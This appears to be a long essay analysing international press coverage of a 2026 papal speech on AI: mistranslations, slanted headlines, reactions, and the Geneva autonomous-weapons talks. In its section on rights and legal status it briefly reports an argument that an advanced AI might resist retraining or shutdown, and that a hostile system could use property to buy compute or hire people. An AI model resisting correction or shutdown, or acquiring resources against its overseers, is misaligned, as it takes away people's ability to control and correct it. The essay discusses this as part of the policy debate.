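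Three months later, Hale (2026) wrote a headline that left out the companies, *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments: Stop Entrusting Human Lives to Artificial Intelligence*. The article reported a speech Leo gave on 28 August to the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, a body of civil servants and scholars of public administration. Leo had called it "one of the serious problems today" that people entrust decisions about human life to machines. Hale's headline turned this description of a problem into an order and addressed it to all the world's governments instead of the professional body Leo was speaking to.

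Both changes are easy to defend. Leo would be unlikely to call something a serious problem if he were happy for it to continue, and civil servants carry out what governments decide. Hale also named the institute in his first paragraph. Only subscribers could read the later part of the post, but that paragraph was free, so anyone who read past the headline could learn who the audience was.

Leo spoke to outside experts in October, so it is more of a stretch to connect that speech to Silicon Valley. Hale's August headline would have suited the October speech better than the speech he wrote it for, because in October Leo gave something like an order, saying that certain decisions "must never be delegated", and spoke to states about what they should do in Geneva.

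Hale suggested to Fortune that Leo keeps returning to AI because a pope will often "reveal different parts" of an encyclical over weeks and months. Leo did so twice in August. A week before he met the administrators, he spoke to a network of Catholic legislators about algorithms that decide "who is seen, who remains invisible", and about the family, which he said AI must never erode. With the administrators, he talked about decisions that people hand over to machines and asked whether humanity would be able to control them.

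The October speech fits the theory as well. But the August speeches also suggest that Leo chooses the parts of the letter that suit each audience. Readers can miss this when a headline describes every speech as a message to the same industry.

### Opponent or ally

Hale usually presents the industry as Leo's opponent. In the August post he repeated another of his remarks to Fortune, that Leo is "something of a quagmire" for Silicon Valley because "he cannot be bought off". He added that the industry had met "a man who wants nothing it sells". These remarks explain why technology companies would find it hard to pressure the pope, but they are weak evidence that the companies and Leo are enemies.

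Hale's other reports suggest a less hostile relationship. *"The Grand Humbling"*, a May post on Letters from Leo about Silicon Valley's response to the encyclical, names David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, and the Catholic broadcaster Raymond Arroyo among the critics. "The men who actually own AI said nothing," Hale wrote. But about a week after the encyclical came out, The Contrarian introduced an interview with Hale by saying that the letter had taken the world by storm, "especially in Silicon Valley". Hale also said on PBS that, according to his sources, Leo thought Anthropic had shown courage in a dispute with the Pentagon in February.

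In September, Hale (2026) reported that three American cardinals had spent several days in August with the leaders of Silicon Valley's main AI companies. Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington disclosed the trip in a Labor Day homily, telling union members that millions of people would lose their current jobs within ten years. The trip shows that senior churchmen could already talk to the companies face to face, so Leo could reach them without his October speech to outside experts.

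Public support from the technology world came mostly from people who do not run AI companies. McLellan (2026) reported in the National Catholic Reporter article *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* that the encyclical was gaining support among technology leaders and policymakers three months after its release. Gates, who co-founded Microsoft, no longer runs it, and a congressman can vote for regulation but does not decide what companies build.

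Charles Camosy, the bioethicist who put Brian Green in touch with Anthropic, is more hopeful about the people inside the companies. Camosy's (2026) invitation, *Pope Leo, come to Silicon Valley*, appeared on 1 July in America, the Jesuit magazine. He argued that popes' actions had twice set off great changes in the world in the past 135 years, and that the AI race called for a pope to act that way again. One of those popes was presumably Leo XIII.

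Two weeks before the October speech, Camosy (2026) returned to the subject in a Washington Examiner article, *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*. He conceded that transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits, has a foothold in Silicon Valley. But he thought many people at the AI companies share the Church's "pro-human vision".

Hale and Camosy would therefore want different things from a message to Silicon Valley. If the industry is an opponent, the pope's role is to pressure it from outside and encourage politicians who might restrain it, but if it contains many allies, he can give them arguments to use with their managers. An engineer who wants to delay an unreliable product can point out that Leo values reliability above power. A speech that treated her as part of the enemy would be less useful to her.

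### Catholic Culture's list

The American site Catholic Culture reported the speech on 31 October without mentioning Silicon Valley. In its headline, the site said that the pope spoke to "scientists", which is a fair description of the outside experts. The report gave the meeting's full title, which presents it as a dialogue between the Vatican and "the Scientific World". It also quoted Leo thanking the participants for sharing their concerns, ideas and proposals, which he called "the first fruits of a transdisciplinary approach". These remarks read more like thanks to advisers than the opening of a rebuke.

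A list of the five considerations follows, mostly in Leo's opening words. It shows that institutions and legal personhood were two of the speech's five subjects, which readers of AP or AFP could easily miss. No other American report's layout showed the proportions of the speech so clearly.

Below the list, the article quotes at length from only two considerations: the warning about rights and legal personhood, and the passage about target lists, border databases and human oversight. It omits the appeal to the states meeting in Geneva, the criticism of people who see AI as a race, and the reference to the "privileged few". These passages show most clearly whom Leo was criticising and whom he wanted to act. Without them, the considerations read more like general principles, which a scientist, a minister or a chief executive could each approve of while leaving somebody else to act on them.

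Catholic Culture's list also gives every item the same weight, though Leo did not. Its fifth item begins just after his words "perhaps the most urgent", so it omits the ranking that AP had stated too firmly.

### Whom Leo was addressing

The official title calls the speech an address to the participants in the meeting, but Leo XIV could expect many more people to read it. The Vatican published the text in English and Spanish as well as Italian. He may have meant some passages for people who were not there, and three of them might be aimed at Silicon Valley.

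The remark about a race is the most promising evidence that Leo was also addressing governments. In the English text that Marcus reproduced, Leo says that people who regard AI's development "merely as a race to be won" risk "forgetting those who are left behind". This describes officials in Washington as well as chief executives, since the White House titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". The United States and China are competing in a race just as companies are, and because Leo speaks to diplomats every week, he probably had both races in mind.

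The "privileged few" could be the owners of the AI companies. The encyclical's complaint about small, influential groups supports this reading. But in October Leo used the phrase while discussing access to care, knowledge and opportunities, so it may also include people who can use the technology. A patient in a well-equipped hospital in a rich country is privileged in this sense, even if she owns no shares in a technology company.

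Some of the people who propose rights or legal personhood for AI may well work in Silicon Valley, but legislators have considered the idea too. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to look into making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", which would be responsible for repairing any damage they caused. That is close to the arrangement Leo warned about. Since only the law can make a system a legal person, the warning is most useful to lawmakers and judges.

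None of the three passages refers to Silicon Valley alone. Reading them as a message to the industry is still useful because it identifies people who could act on the speech at once. Companies can decide, without waiting for a new international body, whether to put reliability above power. They can also reject an application, as Leo said people must sometimes do, by declining to sell it. His first consideration is more practical advice for a developer than for almost anyone else.

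The same reading works badly for the third and fifth considerations. A company can refuse to build lethal autonomous weapons, but it cannot ban them, and a government may find another supplier. A company also cannot provide the independent oversight Leo asked for, because an overseer it appoints and pays is not independent. When a border agency buys a database, the agency decides whether an officer has time to check an entry before stopping a traveller. A reader who took the speech as a message to Silicon Valley might conclude that better behaviour by a few firms would satisfy Leo, when his most specific requests were for things only governments can do.

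The choice between companies and governments also leaves out most people. In *Pope Leo's critique of AI isn't just for tech bros*, a June column in the Washington Examiner, Carney (2026) objected to confining the pope's criticism to the industry. He argued that AI is "merely a tool", but that people cannot be trusted with it until they correct a mistaken idea of who they are. Carney was writing about the encyclical, and his diagnosis is broader than anything Leo said in October.

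However, the October speech supports him on the question of audience. Leo said that AI's future depends on "the choices we make", and that the decisive question is what purpose it should serve. Neither remark is limited to people who build or regulate AI. For example, a head teacher deciding whether software should mark pupils' essays has to ask what the marking is for, and neither Silicon Valley nor the states meeting in Geneva can answer that for her.

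## Coverage in Italy, Brazil, India and other countries

The Vatican's website has menus in ten languages but offers this speech only in English, Spanish and Italian. There is no French, German, Japanese or Portuguese version, although Brazil has more Catholics than any other country. Gizmodo and Catholic Culture could copy Leo's words from the English page, but outlets in most other countries had to translate the speech themselves or use a news agency's translation.

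Leo XIV published the encyclical in more languages than the speech, including Arabic, French and German. An Austrian editor could therefore take the list of things AI systems lack from the encyclical's official German text, but had to translate what Leo said next in the speech about rights and legal personhood.

### The Vatican's English and Italian texts

The English and Italian texts make the same five points, and both include the cautious terms "risks" and "perhaps". They differ in a few words, and the Spanish text that InfoVaticana printed is closer to the Italian.

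| English, from Marcus | Italian, from Leo XIV | Spanish, from InfoVaticana | Literal meaning of the Italian and Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| tools | strumenti | instrumentos | instruments or tools |
| target list | lista di soggetti sospetti | lista de sujetos sospechosos | list of suspects |
| human oversight | controllo umano | control humano | human control, or a human check |
| do not feel joy or pain | non attraversano la gioia e il dolore | no atraviesan la alegría y el dolor | do not pass through joy and pain |

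InfoVaticana put a link to the Vatican's Spanish page above its text of the speech. But its links to the encyclical lead to the Italian version, so the site may have made its own translation of the speech from Italian.

The "target list" most affects what a reader pictures. In English, the phrase suggests people an army intends to kill. Leo then discusses the use of force, the "disarming" of AI and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, so the whole passage seems to be about war, and the border database looks out of place. In Italian, both examples suggest policing, and weapons come up later as a second subject.

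Someone wrongly listed as a suspect may miss a flight or spend a night in a cell, and can sometimes ask a court to remove the name. Someone on a military target list may not find out until the strike. Leo's demand in the fifth consideration, that people should be able to challenge decisions and obtain a remedy, is therefore much more useful to the suspect. Italian readers have more reason than English readers to think of courts rather than generals, though Leo's rule covers both people because it applies to decisions about life, freedom and force.

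Neither the Vatican's page nor Marcus, who listened from a few feet away, records which language Leo spoke. It was most likely English, because Leo is American and many of the experts work in English. The Italian text also has a phrase that looks translated, "personalità legale" for legal personhood, where Italian lawyers normally write "personalità giuridica". If he spoke English, his listeners heard "target list", but that wouldn't prove the English wording came first, since aides may have drafted the speech in one language for him to read in another.

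"Oversight" is a less obvious translation problem. The English text uses the word both for the people who supervise decisions about life and freedom and for the independent bodies that should supervise AI. Leo XIV's Italian text uses "controllo" for the first and "supervisione" for the second. "Controllo" can mean the power to direct something, but it can also mean only a check, as in the phrase for border controls one sentence earlier. English "control" usually has the stronger meaning. Campaigners against autonomous weapons ask for "meaningful human control", which a supervisor who can only watch does not have. A journalist who translates "controllo" as "control" can make Leo sound closer to the campaigners than his English text does.

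Italian newspapers did not need a translator. Any that quoted the official text directly gave their readers the list of suspects and "controllo".

### Spain and Spanish-speaking Latin America

InfoVaticana led with legal personality but printed the speech below its two-paragraph introduction, so readers could see how much else Leo had talked about. The introduction also says Leo recalled that technical progress cannot come before the dignity of the person. That is the site's summary, and his closest remark in the five considerations was that technologies must never become ends in themselves.

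InfoVaticana offers the report in five other languages. The web address of its English version contains the words "machines are instruments, not persons", but the Vatican's English text uses "tools". English-speaking readers who found the speech there would see Leo's best-known phrase in wording he may never have used.

The Spanish outlet El Constitucional led with weapons in *León XIV pide prohibir las armas autónomas* (Corpas, 2026). In the full headline, Leo asks for a ban on autonomous weapons, then demands that AI always remain under human control, and finally calls machines "instruments, not persons". The story ran in a technology section called MásQueMóviles ("more than mobiles"). AP had not mentioned weapons, and AFP had mentioned the ban only in a phrase.

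According to the summary under that headline, the pope asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons and called for international "limits" on AI development. In fact, he encouraged "concrete steps toward" a ban on the weapons, the only product he wanted states to ban. He also asked for institutions, standards and oversight, which could lead to limits. Corpas was more careful than AP about legal personality and kept the word "risk".

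The Spanish word each outlet used for "tools" helps to show where it got its text. El Constitucional and InfoVaticana both used "instrumentos", which is close to the Italian. Perfil, whose text matches AFP's, used "herramientas", the everyday Spanish word and the natural choice for someone translating from English. AFP's version was already in circulation when El Constitucional published its story, about an hour after Perfil. But El Constitucional's headline has both "instrumentos" and "control humano", so it seems to have used the Vatican's text. If so, it made its own decision to lead with weapons.

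The same split appears in the passage about joy and pain. Perfil wrote that AI systems "no sienten alegría ni dolor", which is as blunt as the English "do not feel", while InfoVaticana used the milder "no atraviesan" ("do not go through"). Two Spanish speakers could disagree about how firmly Leo had denied that AI is conscious because they had read different translations.

In Mexico, Tribuna's *Papa León XIV sobre la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) uses "herramientas" ("tools") in its headline and "human creators" in its summary. Leo spoke only of "human responsibility". AFP added the reference to creators, so Tribuna almost certainly took it from the agency, directly or through another outlet. AFP reported that Leo warned against rights and legal personality for AI and argued that responsibility must lie with its creators. Tribuna's summary instead says that he rejected those rights and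 legal personality, and it presents the creators' responsibility as a fact. Readers in a country whose courts have not settled who is liable when an AI system causes harm could conclude that the question is already settled.

AP's version reached Peru, where Leo worked for many years as a missionary and bishop. Gestión's *Papa León XIV* (2026), which credits the agency, has a teaser headline about which challenge in the AI race the pope considers most urgent. The line below it mentions only that he met researchers and experts. AP's own headline named an "institutional ethical framework", but someone who did not open Gestión's article would have learned nothing about institutions.

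AP's headline also used "the AI race" as an ordinary name for the field, and Gestión kept the phrase in its own. Leo had criticised people who see AI "merely as a race to be won".

On 5 November, the Argentine outlet Cenital published a longer piece, *¿Qué nos hace humanos?* ("What makes us human?") (Muro, 2026), whose subject is wider than the speech. According to its summary, AI has confronted the Church with old questions about "conciencia", pain and the soul, and two traditions meet between the Vatican and Silicon Valley. "Conciencia" can mean consciousness or conscience. The encyclical denies that AI has either experiences or a moral conscience, though Leo left out the denial of conscience when he quoted it in October. A Spanish headline saying that AI has no "conciencia" could refer to either denial, while an English-language editor has to choose between the two words. Muro lists "conciencia"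 beside pain, which suggests that it means consciousness here.

Of the two Argentine outlets, Perfil and Cenital, one ran agency copy about legal personality and the other published an essay on human nature. The two Spanish outlets also chose different leads. These choices don't show what a whole country thought of the speech.

### Brazil

The newspaper Gazeta do Povo ran a Portuguese translation of a report by the Catholic News Agency, an American outlet. In the English headline, Leo said that AI could never be a person and that human choices will decide its future. The Portuguese headline, *Papa Leão XIV alerta que IA nunca poderá substituir o ser humano* (Adibuah, 2026), has the pope warning that AI can never replace the human being.

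These are different claims, since a machine can replace a cashier without being a person. A reader worried about losing a job might find the Brazilian headline reassuring, so "warns" is an odd verb for it. Leo gave no such reassurance in the five considerations. The article's first sentence also says that AI can never replace the human person, so Gazeta do Povo did not invent the idea. But it moved the idea into the new headline and dropped the half about human choices, which had accurately summarized Leo's first point.

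The agency's headline also made a stronger claim than the speech. Leo said that machines "are" tools, not persons, while the agency wrote that AI "can never" be a person, which also covers future machines.

Adibuah quotes the two sentences on rights and legal personhood accurately but introduces them as a warning about legal status "comparable" to that of human beings, a comparison Leo did not make. A company is a legal person but cannot vote or marry, and Leo's worry about a "faceless entity" would apply even to an AI system with no more legal standing than a company.

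The article quotes the first consideration at length, including the preference for a reliable system over a very powerful one. It omits the target list, the weapons ban, the common good and the call for institutions, though it includes a remark near the top that regulation of AI should continue. Its last two paragraphs are devoted to Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell. A Brazilian reader would therefore learn that one of the pope's guests fears human extinction, but not that the pope had asked states to act against autonomous weapons. The agency seems to have chosen the material, since the newspaper presents the article as a translation.

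Veja's *Papa Leão XIV dispara contra a concessão de direitos à IA* (2026) had appeared about two hours earlier, in the news magazine's technology section. The headline has Leo hitting out at (literally "firing at") the idea of rights for AI, and adds "they are not persons". This sounds much angrier than Leo did, since he said only that the approach "risks" obscuring responsibility. The headline also mentions rights but not legal personhood, so readers could think mainly about whether AI deserves kind treatment, when Leo's stated concern was for people whom AI harms.

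The line under the headline is far milder, describing the pope as having openly asked for "moderate and responsible" use of AI. This understates Leo's position, since he said that people must sometimes reject an application altogether. Veja credited the article to its own newsroom and illustrated it with an AFP photograph from September. The photograph does not show that the text also came from AFP, and "fires at" is unlike the cautious verb in the agency's opening.

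Both Brazilian headlines came from the second consideration. This is weak evidence of any particular Brazilian concern about AI rights, because one of the two articles was translated from an American agency.

### Austria

*Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*, published by Austria's Catholic news agency Kathpress under its own initials, gave German-speaking readers a full account of the speech, including all five considerations. Like AP's report, it led with institutions. It also quoted the warning about legal personality and kept the word for risk.

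Leo had mentioned only "the States meeting in Geneva in November". Kathpress's most useful addition was to explain that he meant the annual conference on the UN weapons convention, due in the middle of the month. That treaty restricts particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers, and its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new ban. Leo's request for "steps toward" a ban is therefore more realistic than the outright ban in El Constitucional's headline.

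Kathpress, in Austria, translated "target list" as "Zielliste", which follows the English text and keeps the military example. InfoVaticana, in Spain, wrote of a list of suspects instead.

Kathpress's report is less reliable on how Leo's points connect. After listing what machines lack, it said that demands for AI rights or legal personality were "deshalb" ("therefore") problematic. Leo discussed the two subjects side by side without a "therefore", and he objected to legal personality because of the danger to human responsibility. The added word makes his legal argument depend on his claim that AI has no experiences, so a reader who doubts that claim may also dismiss his warning about responsibility.

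Kathpress also reported in its first paragraph that Leo was uneasy about the lack of progress on institutions and oversight. At the start of the speech, Leo had attributed the unease to his audience, and he had not yet brought up that lack of progress.

Kathpress's opening sentence says Leo demanded "concrete" international steps to regulate AI. In the speech, he used "concrete steps" in his appeal about weapons, and his remarks on institutions were much less specific. Kathpress correctly connects the phrase to weapons further down, but its opening makes his call for institutions sound like a definite plan.

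According to a subheading that follows, the final decision must remain with human beings. This is one way to read "certain decisions must never be delegated", but Leo next demanded human oversight, and an overseer does not always make the final decision. A bank manager can oversee a thousand automatic loan refusals by checking a sample and correcting the faulty ones. Under the subheading's rule, a person would have to decide each case.

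Kathpress's German paraphrase also strengthened one of Leo's claims about machines. Leo said that machines do not know "from within" what love or responsibility mean, while Kathpress wrote that they cannot grasp the meaning of such things. A chatbot that explains friendship well might seem to disprove the paraphrase, but it would not disprove Leo's claim, which was about knowledge that comes from having a friend.

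### Japan and India

AFPBB News, AFP's Japanese service, published its version on 31 October under the headline that turned Leo's warning into a rule. The headline also translated "persons" as "ningen", which means human beings, so Leo appears to be insisting that machines are not human. Hardly anyone disagrees with that, but the people he was answering want the law to treat some machines as persons. The headline uses a different word, "jinkaku", for legal personhood, so readers lose the connection that English makes between "person" and "personhood".

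The first sentence of AFPBB News's Japanese translation places responsibility on the people who "developed" the AI agents. AFP's phrase "human creators" had already left out the hospital or border agency that uses a system, and the Japanese makes the omission plainer. The translation is more helpful on human oversight. Leo asked for it to be "informed and responsible", and AFPBB News has him calling for supervision by people who have enough information and ability and whose responsibility is clear. Adding ability is sensible, since an officer can have all the information and still not understand it.

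The Japanese report from AFPBB News ends with the call to ban autonomous weapons. AFP's French text, which Noovo Info carried, has two more paragraphs, on the common good, shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for harm. Someone at the Japanese service probably cut them. Without them, the report leaves out the fourth consideration and everything AFP had kept of the fifth, so its readers did not learn that Leo wanted any new arrangements for governing AI. The French text also explains that the passage about joy and pain comes from the encyclical. The Japanese report does not mention the encyclical, so its readers would have thought the passage was new.

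In India, the newspaper Siraj Daily covered the speech in Malayalam, the main language of the southern state of Kerala. It reported in its headline that the pope had warned that AI agents are not persons but only tools. The wording probably came from the news agency AFP, which spoke of "agents" although Leo did not, since nearly the same headline appeared in Quebec and Lithuania. The word "only", which is not in AFP's French headline, makes the statement slightly more dismissive of the machines, though Leo would probably not have objected.

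The Siraj Daily page shows that AFP's choice of "agents" reached at least one Indian outlet, but a single page in one of India's many languages is little evidence of how the Indian press covered the speech. The headline mentions only "the pope", but the web address wrongly names Pope Francis, who died in 2025, and the page's tags name Benedict XVI, who died in 2022. Someone who saw only the address could easily credit the warning to Francis, especially since he also called AI a tool when he spoke to the G7.

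## How participants, the AI world and readers responded

In his post the next day, Gary Marcus, one of the guests, called Leo "by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders" and wrote that he "fully" endorsed the five considerations. Much of what others in the AI world have published about Leo's views concerns the encyclical, which came out five months before the speech.

### The guests

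Marcus has spent his career comparing human minds with machines, and he founded an AI company that he sold to Uber. He has criticised the industry for years, so his support was predictable, but it went further than it needed to. He accepted all five points, including the denial that AI systems feel joy or pain, though someone could want to ban autonomous weapons and still be unsure whether an AI system feels anything.

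Marcus's post includes a transcript of the remarks he improvised at the private meeting. He agreed with Stuart Russell that the current path is untenable, with Valérie Pisano that it is not inevitable, and with "many" of Max Tegmark's recommendations for what the Vatican's AI commission might propose. He added that "we still have agency".

Marcus said this before the group met Leo, so it is not a reaction to the speech, though it could be mistaken for one because the transcript appears below the pope's words. It shows that some of the guests already believed that the future of AI is open, which was Leo's first consideration. Leo cited his encyclical for that point, so he did not necessarily take it from them, and the organisers had probably invited people who would agree with him.

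Tegmark also praised the Vatican for what a Catholic Culture headline called its "strong moral leadership" on AI. Praise from people who were already worried about AI does not show that Leo persuaded anyone.

### The companies and their employees

The best-known reply to Leo XIV from an AI company came in May, when Christopher Olah of Anthropic spoke at the launch of the encyclical. Leo called it a "great sign of hope" that the two sides could listen to each other "with our differences". Olah's doubts about paragraph 99 also apply to the October speech, but he did not address its newer parts, such as the appeal to the states meeting in Geneva.

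Companies can also answer the Vatican in private. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, on the US bishops' conference website, describes the "Minerva Dialogues", which have brought church leaders together with executives from firms including Google and LinkedIn. The Holy See's talks with technology companies go back nearly a decade. An executive who thought Leo was wrong could tell a cardinal so without starting a public quarrel with the pope. The silence of "the men who actually own AI" after the encyclical, which Christopher Hale stressed, is therefore poor evidence of either agreement or indifference.

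Dulle (2026), in *Tech industry workers gather to read Pope Leo’s A.I. encyclical*, reported on three events where AI industry insiders, from various religions and none, met for "reflective readings" of the encyclical from May. The article appeared in the Jesuit magazine America twelve days after the speech, but the readings were not a response to it.

The events are weak evidence for Charles Camosy's belief that the Church has allies inside the AI companies, because people who choose to read an encyclical are probably more sympathetic to it than their colleagues are, and some may have come to argue with it.

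### Arguments about rights and legal status

Leo said that "some propose" rights or legal personhood for AI. Researchers and lawyers were debating both long before October, and several of their arguments are directly relevant to what he said.

Researchers on AI welfare ask whether AI systems have interests that people should protect. Their strongest argument is that a company may run a great many copies of a model at once, so even a small chance that each one can suffer could justify simple precautions. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly for this reason. The models gained no legal rights, so only Leo's denial that AI systems feel anything counts against the precaution, which would protect nobody if he is right.

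Rights raise a harder problem because somebody has to exercise them on the system's behalf, and that would probably be the company that runs it. If a regulator ordered the company to delete a dangerous model, the company could object that deletion would violate the model's rights. Leo did not make this argument, but it supports his fear that people will use the machine to avoid responsibility.

Some legal scholars favour a limited legal status for AI because they think it would make people safer. An advanced system with its own goals may have little to lose by resisting if its developer can retrain it or switch it off at any time. It would have more to gain from cooperating if it could own property and enforce contracts. Leo's concern for victims does not answer this argument, which is about preventing harm rather than compensating victims afterwards. However, a hostile system could use its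 property to buy computing power or hire people, so the plan depends on the system finding cooperation more rewarding than anything else it could do with the money.

Leo's position also has support from lawyers. In 2018 more than 150 experts in fields including law, robotics and ethics signed an open letter against the European Parliament's idea of "electronic persons". They pointed out that a company, though a legal person, has human beings who represent and direct it, while a robot with the same status might have nobody. Their argument is a more exact version of Leo's worry about the faceless entity. It is also a reply to people who say that AI could have the legal standing of a company.

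### What likes and views can show

Marcus's post shows the numbers 329, 58 and 71 near the top, without labels. On Substack, which hosts his newsletter, these are probably likes, comments and shares. They suggest that the post interested his readers, but those readers are mostly people who chose to follow a well-known critic of the AI industry, not a representative sample of the public. Some of the likes may also have been congratulations on meeting a pope.

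On 29 May Leo posted the passage from paragraph 99 of the encyclical on X, and the news site Zeale reported that the post quickly reached 13 million views. Zeale suggested that this might indicate "a widespread longing" to recover an understanding of what it means to be human. That may be so, but X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so the total includes people who scrolled past it or thought it was wrong.

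The figure is better evidence of how widely the passage had already circulated. Many people had seen the words about joy and pain five months before Leo read them to the experts. They had also seen the denial that AI has a moral conscience, which he left out in October.

Leo posted about AI again on the day of the speech. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes the post, in which he repeated that AI's future is "not pre-determined" and that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one nobody can control. These lines come from the first consideration in his speech, which neither AP nor AFP led with. People who followed the pope on X could therefore have first encountered the speech as a statement about human choice.

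Claims about public opinion also date from May. The headline of the Weirton Daily Times' *Pope's AI warnings match Americans' responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* (2026) presents the encyclical as matching Americans' views. Even if that is right, people can share a general worry about AI without agreeing with each of Leo's five points. A warehouse worker who fears losing her job to a machine may never have considered whether a chatbot should be able to own property. A pollster would have to ask a representative sample about each point separately to learn what the public thought of the speech, and the agencies' reports went out before anyone could have done so.

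### The talks in Geneva

Leo's appeal about autonomous weapons was his only request that could be tested against events within a month. Two outlets made it their main story on 31 October, and both reported it accurately. Silverman wrote in Newsweek that Leo wanted governments to "move toward" a ban, and Constantin (2026) used nearly the same words in *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* for The Next Web.

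Silverman also showed that the pope was joining an existing campaign. In August, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, had said the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". They called the November conference the clearest path to negotiating a binding agreement.

The conference opened on 16 November. Guterres urged delegates to work toward "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had already proposed starting negotiations. Russia's foreign ministry said it was "premature" to argue that the time had come for restrictive measures.

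The talks ended on 21 November without the mandate the seven had wanted. According to AP's report, published by ABC News as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also blamed the United States. Fortune reported that Vice President JD Vance had praised the encyclical when it came out, while others in the Trump administration dismissed it. Despite Vance's praise, the administration did not support a binding ban.

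Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Tegmark was more critical, saying states had agreed that "it is sufficient to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". His view is closer to the standard in Leo's speech of "concrete steps toward banning" the weapons. The countries set a date for a possible text but did not agree that it would ban anything.

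AP mentioned the pope both when the talks opened and when they closed, but neither report refers to the appeal he had made to the same states in October, two weeks before they met. The first report, which AsiaOne published in Singapore as *UN-backed talks consider possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), mentions Leo second, after the "killer robots" themselves. It then cites the encyclical's criticism of a "culture of power" and its rejection of leaving life-and-death decisions to AI. AP's report on the speech had also left out weapons, so none of the three reports covered the appeal.

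The Holy See also made its case directly in Geneva, in a working paper. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the paper's call for a moratorium on developing and using all such weapons. The Holy See also asks for a specific prohibition on those that target human beings or are likely to kill people by accident, and warns that the algorithms of opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and escalate a conflict before anyone could stop it. Leo's argument in October was about the person on the list, whereas this danger would exist even if every target were legitimate.

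InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) adds that the Holy See wanted a binding treaty that would also regulate the autonomous weapons it did not prohibit. A system that shoots down incoming missiles might therefore remain legal, although Leo did not make this distinction in the speech, where he spoke of "banning lethal autonomous weapons". InfoVaticana traces the paper's reasoning to the encyclical and does not mention the speech.

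The paper also revived a 2021 Vatican proposal for an International Organization for Artificial Intelligence to supervise AI development. In October Leo had asked for "effective international institutions" without naming one. Three weeks later, his diplomats were more specific about weapons.

The conference illustrated his complaint that people know the principles but lack institutions to apply them. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of new rules, but the convention requires consensus, so their support was not enough to adopt any. Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. That treaty has more than 160 members, but Russia and the United States never joined.
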